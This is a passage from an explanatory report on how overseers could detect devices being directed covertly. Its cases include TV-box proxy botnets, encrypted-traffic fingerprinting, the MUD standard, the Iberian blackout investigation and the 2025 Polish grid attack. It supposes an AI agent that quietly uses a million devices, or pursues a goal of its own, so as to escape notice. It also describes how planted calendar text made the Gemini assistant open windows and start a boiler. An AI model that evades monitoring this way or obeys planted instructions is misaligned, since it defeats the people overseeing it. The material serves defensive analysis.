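In another case, the first sign came from the network. Plume manages home Wi-Fi for more than 450 internet providers and monitors 40 million households. According to a Plume press release (2026), a customer raised an alert, and Plume's operations centre then found abnormal outbound traffic from an unusually high number of streaming devices. Plume does not specify whether the customer was a household or an internet provider. The traffic was heavy enough to make home networks unstable. Plume's *SuperProxy* says the first question was "hardware fault or malicious intent?" Engineers at the Saudi refinery faced much the same question in June 2017.

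Plume took months to find out that the SuperBox, a media player that sells for $300 to $500, was relaying strangers' traffic through its owners' internet connections. The software responsible came from the device's app store. Each box made tens of thousands of connection requests a day to thousands of different destinations.

Plume found close to 10,000 of these boxes, about one for every 4,000 households it monitors. At that rate, an internet provider with 20,000 customers would have five. If those five customers complained about slow internet, the provider would probably just replace their cables. Plume had the advantage of seeing across hundreds of providers, and it could also buy a SuperBox and examine it.

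Targets also notice botnets, at least when the botnets attack them. The Aisuru botnet floods websites and game servers with so much traffic that they stop working. Krebs on Security (2025) describes logs from an attack on October 8, 2025 that listed the internet providers whose customers' connections the traffic came from. Of the 20 largest sources, 11 were American providers. The customers themselves presumably noticed a slow connection that evening, if anything.

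Other discoveries came from researchers. Dutch authorities dismantled a botnet of more than 17 million devices in May 2026 after a security researcher reported it, according to Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026). Researchers at Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, worked with the Hollywood studios' trade association to buy popular TV boxes and take them apart. The studios were interested because such boxes are often sold for watching pirated television.

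Synthient also helped Google and its partners take down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes, in autumn 2026. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) quotes Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, calling that number "highly conservative". The same malware turned up in karaoke machines and telehealth devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the manufacturer, Videostrong, built and ran the botnet itself. A manufacturer running its own botnet is about the worst case for an overseer who relies on manufacturers to report problems.

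Almost all of these botnets drew the attention of advertisers, game server operators or internet providers who were losing money or service. An AI that used a million devices lightly, without causing such losses, might not be noticed by any of them. The KV botnet is a better comparison for that case. It was small and carried traffic quietly, and the people who exposed it were investigating break-ins elsewhere.

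The companies that run proxy networks also show goal-directed behaviour, finding another way to the same end when one is blocked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that operators cut off from their devices by an earlier action began buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. Somebody who watched only the original network would have seen it shrink and might have thought the problem was solved. In July 2026 Google acted with the FBI against NetNut, a proxy network of at least 2 million devices. In one week of June 2026, Google had seen 316 separate groups of attackers using addresses that it suspected were NetNut's, so even correctly identifying the network would not have shown who was behind a particular connection.

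### What encrypted traffic gives away

Several academic teams have measured how much an observer can learn about a household device from the timing, volume and destinations of its encrypted traffic.

In *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019) tested 81 devices in laboratories in the United States and Britain, running 34,586 experiments such as switching a device on or speaking to it. For 30 of the devices, a passive eavesdropper could reliably infer what the device or its user was doing. Seventy-two devices contacted at least one party other than their maker, most of them presumably for ordinary reasons such as rented cloud storage. This makes an unfamiliar destination a less reliable sign of trouble.

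An observer can infer what a device is doing from encrypted traffic because the device repeats the same patterns of messages. Suppose a smart plug always receives a 300-byte message when it turns on and replies with a 120-byte one. An observer who has seen this a few times in a laboratory can find the same pair of sizes in a home's traffic without decrypting anything. *Packet-Level Signatures for Smart Home Devices* (Trimananda, Varmarken and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that automates this. The tool learned patterns of message size and direction from devices such as plugs, thermostats and cameras, then detected the devices or their actions with an average recall above 97 per cent, missing fewer than 3 in 100. The patterns were distinctive even among hundreds of millions of messages from real networks.

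An internet provider has less data to analyse, because it typically records only a small sample of the traffic to save storage. Even so, in *A Haystack Full of Needles*, Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues (2020) identified millions of household devices within hours from sparse samples at a major provider. They could recognise products from more than 77 per cent of the manufacturers they studied. So a provider could probably work out which of its customers own a particular smart speaker. Customers may not want it to, and the paper notes the privacy problem.

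These methods only work if somebody has already studied the device. A new product has no known pattern, and a software update can change an old one. The methods are also much better at showing what a device did than why. An observer can learn that a plug turned on at 2 a.m., and perhaps that a thousand plugs of the same make turned on in the same minute, which would be worth investigating. But as with the forty towns' water tanks, the cause could be innocent, and the message sizes would be the same either way.

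### A device that declares its contacts

A device's manufacturer could tell the network what the device normally does, so the network would not have to learn it. The *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, usually called MUD (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019), sets out a way to do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 8520.

When a lamp that supports Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) joins a home network, it gives the network the address of a file its maker has published. A program called the MUD manager fetches the file and checks the maker's digital signature on it. The file lists the lamp's legitimate contacts, such as the maker's server and the household's lighting hub, so nobody has to record the lamp's normal traffic first. The MUD manager turns the list into rules, and the router blocks the lamp's other connections. If the lamp tries to contact a bank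 in another country, the attempt fails and can trigger an alarm.

This works very well for a lamp but badly for a TV box, because the standard is meant for devices with only a few purposes, and a box that runs whatever apps its owner installs has no short list of contacts. Even so, a box that contacted thousands of destinations a day would violate any reasonable declaration. The bigger problem is that the maker writes the list. If Google is right about XCPE, Videostrong would have declared which servers its own boxes should contact. MUD also relies on the router to enforce the rules, so it would have done little about the KV botnet, which infected routers.

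Adoption of MUD has been slow. A guide NIST published in 2021 showed it working on home and small-business networks with equipment from several companies. But the standard is voluntary, and few consumer devices come with a declaration or home routers with the ability to read one. Device makers and router companies each gain little from supporting MUD until the other does.

*Clear as MUD* (Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that writes a declaration from a recording of a device's traffic, without the maker's cooperation, and applies it to 28 consumer devices. Like any baseline, a declaration made this way treats whatever was recorded as normal. If a TV box was infected in the factory, its declaration would list the botnet's servers as normal contacts.

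### The calendar invitation and the boiler

In all of these cases, the device or something near it had been infected, but an AI assistant that controls a home can cause unwanted actions even when every device is uninfected and working properly.

Gemini, Google's assistant, can read a user's calendar and email and operate household devices. In August 2025, researchers showed that it would follow instructions planted in a calendar invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports that the assistant opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a user's apartment. Android Authority counts 14 attack scenarios in the study, several of which did not involve appliances. The researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical.

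The researchers had told Google in February, and Google worked with them on fixes before they published. Google's defences include asking the user to confirm sensitive actions and filtering for planted instructions. The researchers reassessed the risk and concluded that such measures could reduce it to between very low and medium.

The demonstration matters for detection because a command caused by planted text reaches the device by the same route as one a resident requested. When a resident asks for the boiler to come on, the assistant passes the request to a smart-home service, which sends the boiler a command through the resident's account. When planted text is the cause, the assistant makes the same request to the same service. The boiler receives a valid command from the usual server under the right account, so it has little basis for rejecting it.

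The household traffic studies support this. Trimananda and colleagues tested their patterns on actions triggered by a phone in the home, by a phone elsewhere and by home-automation software, and the patterns worked in all three cases. That suited a tool meant to detect events however they started. But an overseer could tell from the traffic only that the boiler came on, not whether the resident wanted it, a stranger had planted the instruction, or the assistant was pursuing a goal of its own. A MUD declaration would not help either, because the boiler would be contacting only a permitted server, just as living off the land in a power company relies on legitimate tools.

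The difference does appear in the assistant's records. A log of what the model read and did next would show that a resident asked about Thursday's meetings and that the assistant then opened a window. That mismatch is good evidence that something went wrong, and the cause would be found in the text of the invitation. Google holds these records, but the window's maker and the internet provider don't, and the resident is unlikely to have looked at them.

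The user knows whether she asked for the window to be open, which no log can establish with certainty. Asking her to confirm records her answer before the window moves. Confirmation works less well when she gets so many requests that she stops reading them, or for actions she has told the assistant to carry out while she is asleep.

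## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: ruling out an attacker

In the cases so far, it was hard to notice that someone was directing the devices. After the blackout of April 28, 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal, investigators instead had to determine whether there was an attacker at all. Many generators had disconnected from the grid in about 90 seconds, and investigators have found no sign that anyone directed them. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

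Many people suspected an attack. Spain's top criminal court quickly announced an investigation into possible "cyber sabotage", the World Economic Forum (2025) reported. A day after the blackout, Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, said its early investigation showed no intrusion, but the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had not yet ruled out any cause.

A committee set up by the Spanish government investigated the blackout and finished its report in mid-June 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also convened a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report on March 20, 2026.

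### How a high voltage spreads

Some of the power in an alternating-current grid flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power. Capacitors produce it, and coils, such as those in motors, absorb it. If the grid produces more than it absorbs, the voltage rises.

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a line's production stays roughly constant, while its absorption grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter, so a lightly loaded line produces more than it absorbs and raises the voltage.

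Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously to hold the voltage steady. Red Eléctrica also has shunt reactors, large coils that its staff switch on or off by hand. Wind and solar plants in Spain did not respond to voltage, because the rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When a solar plant stopped generating, it therefore also stopped absorbing reactive power.

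Generators also have protection, an embedded controller that measures the voltage and disconnects the equipment before it is damaged. On Spain's 400-kilovolt network, generators must stay connected indefinitely at up to 435 kilovolts and for an hour at up to 440. Each disconnection raises the voltage for the remaining generators, because the grid absorbs less reactive power and its lines carry less current.

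Suppose three solar plants disconnect when the grid voltage reaches 436, 438 and 441 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. Nothing happens at 435, but at 436 the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 439. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 442 and disconnects the third. An observer would see three plants disconnect in quick succession, although no message passed between them.

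### The oscillations before the collapse

At 12:03, half an hour before the blackout, the grid's voltage, frequency and power began rising and falling together about every 1.6 seconds (0.63 hertz). This oscillation lasted nearly five minutes, and the voltage at one substation swung across a range of 31 kilovolts. A slower oscillation, about one cycle every five seconds (0.21 hertz), began at 12:19 and lasted just over three minutes.

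Engineers recognised the slower oscillation as one of the European grid's natural patterns of movement, which grid operators have catalogued. The grid behaves somewhat like a row of weights joined by springs. In this pattern, Spain and Portugal swing against the centre of the continent, which swings against Turkey. Generators thousands of kilometres apart speed up and slow down in a fixed pattern without anyone coordinating them.

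The 12:03 oscillation was too fast to fit the usual patterns, which suggested a local source. The Spanish committee linked it to the operation of one installation, whose name it redacted. Bialek describes it as a forced oscillation caused by faulty controls at a solar plant. An engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple* says the European panel also found that generators feeding the grid through power converters had forced the oscillation. He adds that the exact role of the two oscillations in the blackout is unclear.

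Identifying the plant greatly narrows the search, but investigators cannot tell from a voltage recording whether a controller was badly tuned or somebody altered it. They would have to compare its program and settings with a trusted copy, as investigators did at the Saudi refinery.

The faster oscillation also died away and then returned at 12:16, after operators had acted against it. This looks more like the thermostat than like the persistence of a goal-directed opponent, because the oscillation came back weaker, at the same frequency and with no change of means.

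The operators' response made the later collapse more likely. They cut exports to France, reconnected power lines to strengthen the network and changed how a direct-current link to France worked. These steps damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, according to Modern Power Systems' report on the panel's earlier findings. The operators had also switched off several reactors because the swings had pulled the voltage down in places. They reconnected five between 12:26 and 12:28 and ordered a gas plant in the south to start, but the plant needed an hour and a half to do so.

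An alarm based on the usual limits would have given little warning. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, none of the oscillations met the criteria on Europe's scale for grid incidents. Even the final surge in Spain did not count as a voltage violation, because the voltage stayed above 110 per cent of normal for only 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

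### Ninety seconds

At 12:32 the voltage began to climb across the Spanish transmission network. At one substation it rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. During that minute the grid lost about 525 megawatts of generation in small amounts around the country. The Spanish committee attributes 317 megawatts of this to generators of less than 1 megawatt each, so there were more than 300 of them. If most were rooftop systems of about 5 kilowatts, there were some 60,000.

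The larger losses started at 12:32:57, when a transformer in Granada disconnected a group of plants that were supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing a good deal of reactive power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists a loss of 727 megawatts in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and then 928 megawatts across five provinces at about 12:33:17.

Soon afterwards, one plant disconnected when the voltage at its connection point was 443.8 kilovolts, higher than the plant was required to withstand. The committee regards disconnections from then on as expected. The grid's frequency fell as generation was lost, and automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance. This is the standard response to a power shortage, but it further reduced the load on the lines and may have raised the voltage. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and by 12:33:30 the grid had lost all power.

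The panel found no single cause, but its final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, calls the ineffectiveness of voltage control in Spain "the key phenomenon". Some conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and only about 58 per cent of shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The Spanish committee adds that one power station due to help control voltage in the south had broken down the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it.

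Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. The Granada transformer disconnected because of high voltage on the plants' side, while the transmission network was still below its 435-kilovolt limit. An investigator looking for sabotage would want to examine any device that acts before it should. Many devices did so that day, and poor settings could explain their behavior.

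### The search for an intruder

The Spanish committee created a separate cybersecurity group drawn from the military, the intelligence service and civilian agencies. It formed six rapid-response teams, with more than 75 people in all, which examined the control centres of 14 companies. The teams asked for records of remote logins, firewall and antivirus data, network diagrams, activity logs and recordings from network probes, and collected about 133 gigabytes of data.

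The teams prioritized the 15 minutes before the collapse, then the rest of that day, then the day before, and went back no more than seven days. They also checked over 1,000 internet addresses against databases of known threats, compared what they found with past attacks on power grids, and watched online forums for claims of responsibility.

Investigators found no malware, unauthorised access or movement between office and control networks. The committee concluded that there was no sign of a cyberattack that could have caused the blackout in the organisations it had analysed. It qualified that conclusion by stating the limits of its investigation, which are considerable.

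The committee put the work on digital systems at more than 1,200 hours. If that covers everyone involved, it comes to about two working days each. Some companies had no central store of logs, and others did not feed all the useful records into theirs. Only some had network probes. The plan included visits to Red Eléctrica and the companies' control centres, but for the power plants it relied on documents and on data requested through those centres. Investigators can learn little from a control centre search about a rooftop inverter, the device that turns a solar panel's output into alternating current, if no control centre operates it.

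The seven-day window was also short compared with the intrusions at the Saudi refinery and at Littleton, which lasted months. It was reasonable for finding commands that set off the collapse, but much less suited to finding out who might have entered a network in the winter.

The committee could not compel companies to provide data, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. Solar plants often share a grid connection through a jointly owned company, and the partners sometimes debated whether to take part, which delayed the data. The committee asked 67 organisations for permission to publish their information, and only one agreed, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

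Companies have since had more reason to be careful about what they disclose. Bialek notes that Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026. In November the oil and energy company Repsol went to court, according to Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026). An owner who fears a penalty for a wrongly set device might prefer not to find the device's records.

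### Generators without records

The European panel had longer to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* dates the panel's first meeting to May 12, 2025, ten months before the final report. The panel's task was to explain why the grid failed, not to search computers for an intruder. It requested meter readings, disconnection orders and alarm logs from grid operators, large generators, large consumers, inverter makers and owners of small solar installations.

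The panel could not identify why certain generators disconnected before the blackout, because their fault recordings were missing or empty. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the owners all said they had not supplied the data because they did not have it. These generators were the first to disconnect, so they matter more for determining whether an attacker was involved than the hundreds that followed once the voltage was extreme.

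Information about the smallest generators was even poorer. The panel's presentation cites one inverter company's report that household-scale units had disconnected, and only estimates the total loss. Bialek says the causes of many disconnections remain unknown because grid operators can see so little of the generation on local networks.

The panel also warned that some of the data lacked timestamps accurate enough to establish the exact order of events. For example, the Spanish committee lists two disconnections 27 milliseconds apart. If one owner's clock was off by a tenth of a second, they could have happened in the opposite order, and investigators could mistake an effect for a cause.

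According to another engineer quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, the panel used simulations where data was unavailable. A good simulation can show that the grid could have collapsed without an attacker, but not what a particular inverter in Badajoz actually did, because the modeller has to assume its settings.

When the panel's factual report came out in October 2025, Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, The Sun Malaysia reported. An attack looks very unlikely, mainly because weak voltage control, poor settings and ordinary physics explain the collapse without one. The clean logs are some further evidence that the control centres weren't attacked, but almost no evidence that the small generators weren't.

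### Telling a cascade from a command

An investigator can weigh a piece of evidence by asking how much more probable it is if there was an attack than if there was not. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 19 that there was an attack, a probability of 5 per cent. At 445 kilovolts, hundreds of generators would disconnect with or without an attack, so the number that disconnected together hardly matters and the odds stay at 1 to 19. If she then finds a disconnection command from an unknown account, and judges this 100 times more probable if there was an attack, the odds rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84 per cent.

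Devices can act together because they share settings, as well as physics. If a manufacturer ships thousands of inverters with the same voltage limit, those in the same district will tend to disconnect at the same moment. A shared timetable can have the same effect. At 6 p.m. on April 24, four days before the blackout, Spain's scheduled exports to France rose and solar output increased by about 900 megawatts, partly because electricity prices had turned from zero or negative to positive. Voltages dropped across the country within three minutes. The solar plants had responded to the market, much as forty towns might fill their water tanks when a night tariff begins.

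Statistical measures of coordination face the same difficulty because they have to account for causes that the devices share. A real attack can produce a similar pattern, as when intruders struck about thirty Polish energy sites in December 2025.

To tell a cascade from an attack, investigators need a record from each device of the voltage it measured, the limit at which it was set to disconnect, and any command it received, all timed by a common clock. In a cascade, each device disconnects because the voltage it measured passed its limit. If someone was directing the devices, some should have disconnected at a normal voltage or just after a command.

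The record also needs to show who changed each setting and when. Without that history, investigators could not distinguish a limit that an installer set too low in 2019 from one that an unknown account lowered last week, because both would cause a disconnection at the same voltage. A small generator that does not record why it disconnected is unlikely to have kept this information.

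## Poland, December 2025: attacks on thirty energy sites and two heating plants

On December 29, 2025, intruders damaged controllers at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland, tried to destroy the data of a heating plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, and stopped the turbine at a smaller heating plant. Unlike the devices that disconnected together in Spain eight months earlier without anyone directing them, these sites were attacked deliberately. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) describes this as the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources, the small generators scattered across a grid.

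As far as anyone has established, people ran the operation, and AI probably wrote part of one program they used. It is still the closest documented case to many small controllers being used for a single purpose. Most of the public detail comes from CERT Polska, a Polish national team that responds to computer security incidents. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on January 30, 2026, covers the farms and the larger heating plant. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, covers the smaller plant, whose staff at first saw no sign of an attack.

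### Thirty substations out of contact

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts. A remote terminal unit (RTU) links the substation to the company that runs the regional grid, and small converters connect older equipment to the network.

The intruders disabled the RTUs, leaving them restarting repeatedly at most of the affected farms and deleting their files at others. The regional grid operators lost their readings from the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. Dragos's explanation, reported by SecurityWeek, is that most industrial devices stay in their last known state when communications fail. The controller on the town's water tank would likewise keep filling it to 3 metres if its radio link broke.

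Each party therefore saw little that was unusual. A regional grid operator saw that some farms had stopped reporting, but communication links also fail for ordinary reasons, and Poland had snowstorms that day. A farm's owner was still selling electricity and had nobody at the substation to notice an RTU that kept restarting. PSE, which runs the national transmission grid, saw no effect on the stability of the power system. According to CERT Polska, there would have been none even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

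A detector that monitored voltage, frequency or output would have detected nothing unusual. The evidence was the missing data, which was much more informative to someone who could see that thirty sites had stopped sending data on the same day. Neither of CERT Polska's reports identifies who first made that connection, or at what time.

The intruders could have been detected earlier. Mikronika, a Polish company that made the RTUs at some of the farms, later recovered part of their logs, which showed that on December 25 someone had scanned the network and tried to log in at every farm that used the company's RTUs. The same activity at all of those farms on Christmas Day is hard to explain as maintenance. But each farm's logs were stored on its own devices, and nobody compared them until the devices were already broken. Dragos, which investigated at one of the affected organisations, found that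 the intruders had got into many of the sites without being detected, according to Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites*.

It is unclear whether the intruders wanted to cut off power. CERT Polska says their access was enough to put generation at risk. Szała (2026), a director at Mikronika, says in *Cyberbezpieczeństwo infrastruktury krytycznej* that the intruders could have switched the farms off but did not, and that they hit more farms than CERT Polska's first report described. Dragos saw no sign of commands to the equipment behind the RTUs, but could not rule out an attempt because the sites had logged too little. Generation never stopped, so any command the intruders sent must have failed.

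Dragos thought the attack looked rushed and opportunistic. CERT Polska compares it to arson, because the intruders destroyed things and asked for no ransom. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither explains why the intruders would target thirty substations and leave the turbines running.

### A destructive program at the larger heating plant

A combined heat and power plant generates electricity and pipes the leftover heat to homes. At the larger of the two plants, CERT Polska found traces of intruders dating from March 2025, nine months before the attack. By July, the intruders had copied the organisation's central database of accounts and passwords. They were particularly interested in machines with "scada" in their names. They worked mostly in business hours and partly used tools already installed on the systems, so much of what they did would have looked routine.

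In the spring or summer, the plant's endpoint software, which runs on each computer and watches how other programs behave, flagged a likely attempt to steal passwords. Szała says the plant's security systems recorded both this intrusion and the one at the end of the year, but nobody dealt with the alerts. The stolen passwords were still valid in November. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions, although the interest in industrial systems suggests it.

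On December 29 the intruders sent out a wiper, a program that destroys the data on a computer. The antivirus software did not recognise the file, which was new. The wiper had already started on more than 100 machines when the endpoint software stopped it using canary files, which are decoys that no legitimate program has any reason to change. Any change to a canary file sets off an alarm, so the method works without a description of the malware.

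The intruders then altered the wiper and tried again. ESET, the security company whose software was on the machines, found three versions, and its software appears to have obstructed all of them. Timestamps in the files put the second version at 13:17 UTC and the third at 14:10. These are easy to forge, but they fit the course of the day. IOActive (2026) estimates that the attacker lost about 50 minutes. The intruders also tried another method of overwriting the plant's server disks.

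This is goal-directed behaviour. It is unusually well documented because the endpoint software recorded each attempt, while the thirty substations had no comparable records.

The outcome was also partly luck. According to Szała, the intruders had enough control over the plant's network to switch off the protective software, but for some reason they did not.

### A stoppage blamed on a contractor

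At about seven the same morning, a steam turbine and a water-treatment system stopped at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. A contractor's engineers were doing maintenance there, and the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake, much as the engineers at the Saudi refinery had assumed a fault in June 2017. The staff got the plant running again before any customer lost heat, and reported the event to the authorities for information only.

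The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* calls the report of the stoppage low-priority. CERT Polska opened an investigation anyway because it knew what had happened elsewhere that day and thought the stoppage might be an attack.

The odds calculation from the Iberian case shows how strongly the date suggests an attack. Suppose that one in 200 stoppages at plants under maintenance is an attack, so the odds start at about 1 to 200. Suppose also that an attack on this plant had an even chance of falling on the same day as the attacks on the farms. A contractor's mistake could have happened on any day of the year, so the chance of it falling on that day was 1 in 365. The coincidence is therefore about 180 times more probable if the stoppage was an attack, which raises the odds of an attack to nearly even.

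That is too generous, because mistakes cluster when contractors are on site. If a mistake was ten times as likely that day as on an average day, the factor drops to about 18 and the probability of an attack to about 8 per cent. That would still justify phoning a plant that heats 50,000 people's homes during a cold snap.

The plant's staff didn't know any of this unless they had heard about the farms, so it was sensible for them to blame the contractor. The Polish authorities apparently had suspicions early, because the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026) already mentioned two heating plants on January 15. CERT Polska left the smaller plant out of its January report because the analysis, which took more than three months, was not finished.

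### Working backwards from the turbine

The investigators worked back from the stopped turbine to find out who had stopped it, but the most obvious evidence, the logs in the PLCs that ran the turbine and the water treatment, was gone. The plant's staff had erased the logs when they restored the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups to shorten the outage. Siemens, which made the PLCs, confirmed that nobody could recover the logs.

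Other logs had survived, including records of traffic on the plant's network. Investigators used them to trace the intruders' activity to another PLC in the plant, which had a built-in mobile modem. CERT Polska notes that attacks launched from a PLC are unusual.

Before they left, the intruders damaged the part of this PLC's storage that it needed to start. The staff tried a factory reset, which did not help. CERT Polska's laboratory prepared to remove the memory chip from the circuit board, but recovered no useful logs from the device.

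The investigators had no logs from the PLC, so they had to guess how someone had reached it and then test the guess. They first considered whether it had been left open to the internet by accident, but ruled this out by checking which devices of that type had been visible at Polish internet addresses at the time. Then they learned that the PLC communicated with the regional grid operator over a private mobile network, separate from the public internet. The mobile provider might therefore have records of who else had contacted the PLC.

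The mobile operator's logs and the plant's own, whose times matched, led investigators to a router at one of the wind farms that the intruders had attacked. The intruders had reset this router as well, but its old software kept a list of events through the reset, and the list showed several logins in December. According to The Record, the investigators could reconstruct the attack only because of that old software. A more recent version would have erased the list.

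The finished account runs from December 18, when the intruders began to explore the mobile network, to the morning of December 29. They tried to log in to the plant's firewall and failed, then failed again three days later. On Sunday, December 21, they scanned the plant's internal network. In one part of it they started with the address of the SCADA system, which suggests that they already knew where it was. On Christmas Day they connected to three PLCs, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

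On December 29 the intruders were active in the plant's network from about 5:30 until 10:10. The staff started restoring equipment at about 7:30, so for more than two and a half hours they were repairing what they took for a contractor's mistake while the intruders were still connected. Near the end, the intruders opened the SCADA system's web page, most likely to see what they had achieved. Then they destroyed the PLC they had come through, reset the wind farm's router about half an hour later, and then reset its firewall, which erased the firewall's logs. They had also reset the firewalls at the other farms that day, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of them.

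The heating plant and the wind farm had no dealings with each other and shared only a mobile network, whose records belonged to a phone company. An overseer at either site could have examined every device the site owned and still not found out what happened at the other.

The staff were right to hurry, even though the turbine PLCs' logs were lost, because nobody should leave a heating plant off in a Polish winter to preserve evidence. If the PLCs could send their logs elsewhere as they wrote them, doing so would have kept a copy safe from both the intruders and the repair. Where PLCs can't do this, somebody has to copy the memory before the reset, and staff who think a contractor pressed the wrong button have as little reason to do that as the Saudi engineers had in June 2017.

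### Signs of a script

At the smaller plant, the intruders also disabled three network switches and seven of the converters that link older equipment to the network. CERT Polska concludes with high confidence that they automated this, based on the timing of the requests each device received. The report does not give the intervals, but a person changing settings by hand might take 40 seconds on one device and 90 on the next, whereas a script (a short program that carries out a list of steps) sends the same requests to each device at nearly the same intervals.

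At the wind and solar farms, the clue was that the intruders damaged devices in ascending order of their numerical network addresses. If an attempt failed, the attack did not continue to the later addresses in that part of the network. For example, if a substation had six devices at addresses 11 to 16 and the attempt on number 14 failed, investigators would find 11, 12 and 13 broken, and 15 and 16 untouched.

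Ascending order is weak evidence of automation by itself, since people also work down a list. The stop is stronger evidence, because a person who could not break number 14 would probably try number 15, while a simple script with no error handling would end there. CERT Polska says only that the activity within individual substations appears to have been at least partly automated, which seems about right.

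Dragos put more weight on manual work. According to Zero Day, Dragos noted that the operation lacked the coordinated sequence of steps used against Ukraine's grid in 2015, probably because each site needed different manual actions and no single tool could attack them all. Both accounts can be true if the intruders ran scripts inside a substation but moved from one substation to the next by hand. CERT Polska also thinks that some failed logins at the smaller plant, a week before the attack, were manual.

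Neither clue is evidence of an AI. The regular timing of the requests shows that a program sent them, but a person or an AI agent could have written and started that program. The stop at the first failure is, if anything, evidence against an agent at that step, because an agent would probably have tried something else.

AI probably played a small part that day. The intruders also attacked a manufacturing company, apparently because they happened to have access to it, and used a different wiper there. CERT Polska judges that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, probably wrote the wiper's function for overwriting files. The function's layout and style differed from the rest of the script, and it contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. It also used a method that looks faster than overwriting a whole file but is much slower in practice.

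The analysts recognised the AI's work by the poor quality of the code. This clue will probably become less useful as models write better code, and it is available only when investigators can read the code. It also doesn't show who decided to run the program. Everything else about the attack on the manufacturer is consistent with a person using an AI as a programming aid.

### One intruder, but which one?

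CERT Polska concluded in its January report that the same group carried out all the attacks. Some similarities between the sites are stronger evidence of this than others. The farms suffered similar damage, but they also used similar equipment with similar settings, so two unrelated intruders who exploited the same weakness might have caused much the same damage. Similarly, shared settings had made Spanish generators disconnect together.

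The wiper is better evidence that one group was responsible. The copy on a computer at one of the renewable sites matched the first version at the larger heating plant, except for one blanked-out line. Nobody had published this program, so two separate groups would be unlikely to have it. The intruders also used some of the same servers against several organisations. The evidence linking the smaller plant to the other attacks is the trail through the wind farm's router and the plant's converters, which the intruders had disabled with the same series of changes as at the farms.

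ESET attributed the wiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. The wiper resembled an earlier one that ESET confidently assigns to Sandworm, and the intruders had distributed it in Sandworm's usual way. Sandworm also has a record of attacking energy companies, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. However, ESET noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its activity in Poland. Dragos reached the same view with moderate confidence, naming Electrum, its term for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

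CERT Polska disagreed. It found that the servers and hijacked routers the intruders had used largely matched published descriptions of those used by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which The Hacker News describes as linked to another Russian agency, the FSB. The group had long been interested in the energy sector, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before. CERT Polska considered the resemblance between the wipers too general to prove anything, and said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

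ESET and CERT Polska mostly looked at different evidence. ESET had the wiper but said it had not seen how the intruders got in. It therefore limited its attribution to the wiper and allowed that another group might have gained access and handed it over, as it had seen happen in Ukraine. CERT Polska had evidence of the intruders' network connections. This seems stronger evidence for the operation as a whole, because a programming style is easier to share or copy than a network of hijacked routers, though groups sometimes share those too.

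Britain and the EU's member states later agreed with CERT Polska, attributing the attack to the FSB's Centre 16 on July 13, 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. Holyrood (2026) reports that Britain lists Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among Centre 16's other names. The announcement did not include the evidence. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. CERT Polska's August report does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone, although the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* blames Centre 16 for sabotage against "combined heating and power plants", in the plural.

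Investigators took more than six months to get this far, even though the intruder reused a program and a set of servers. An AI agent that wrote a new program for each site would leave less evidence for the kind of comparison ESET made. Investigators would then have to rely more on the connections and on any records the AI provider had.

### Reporting faults as well as attacks

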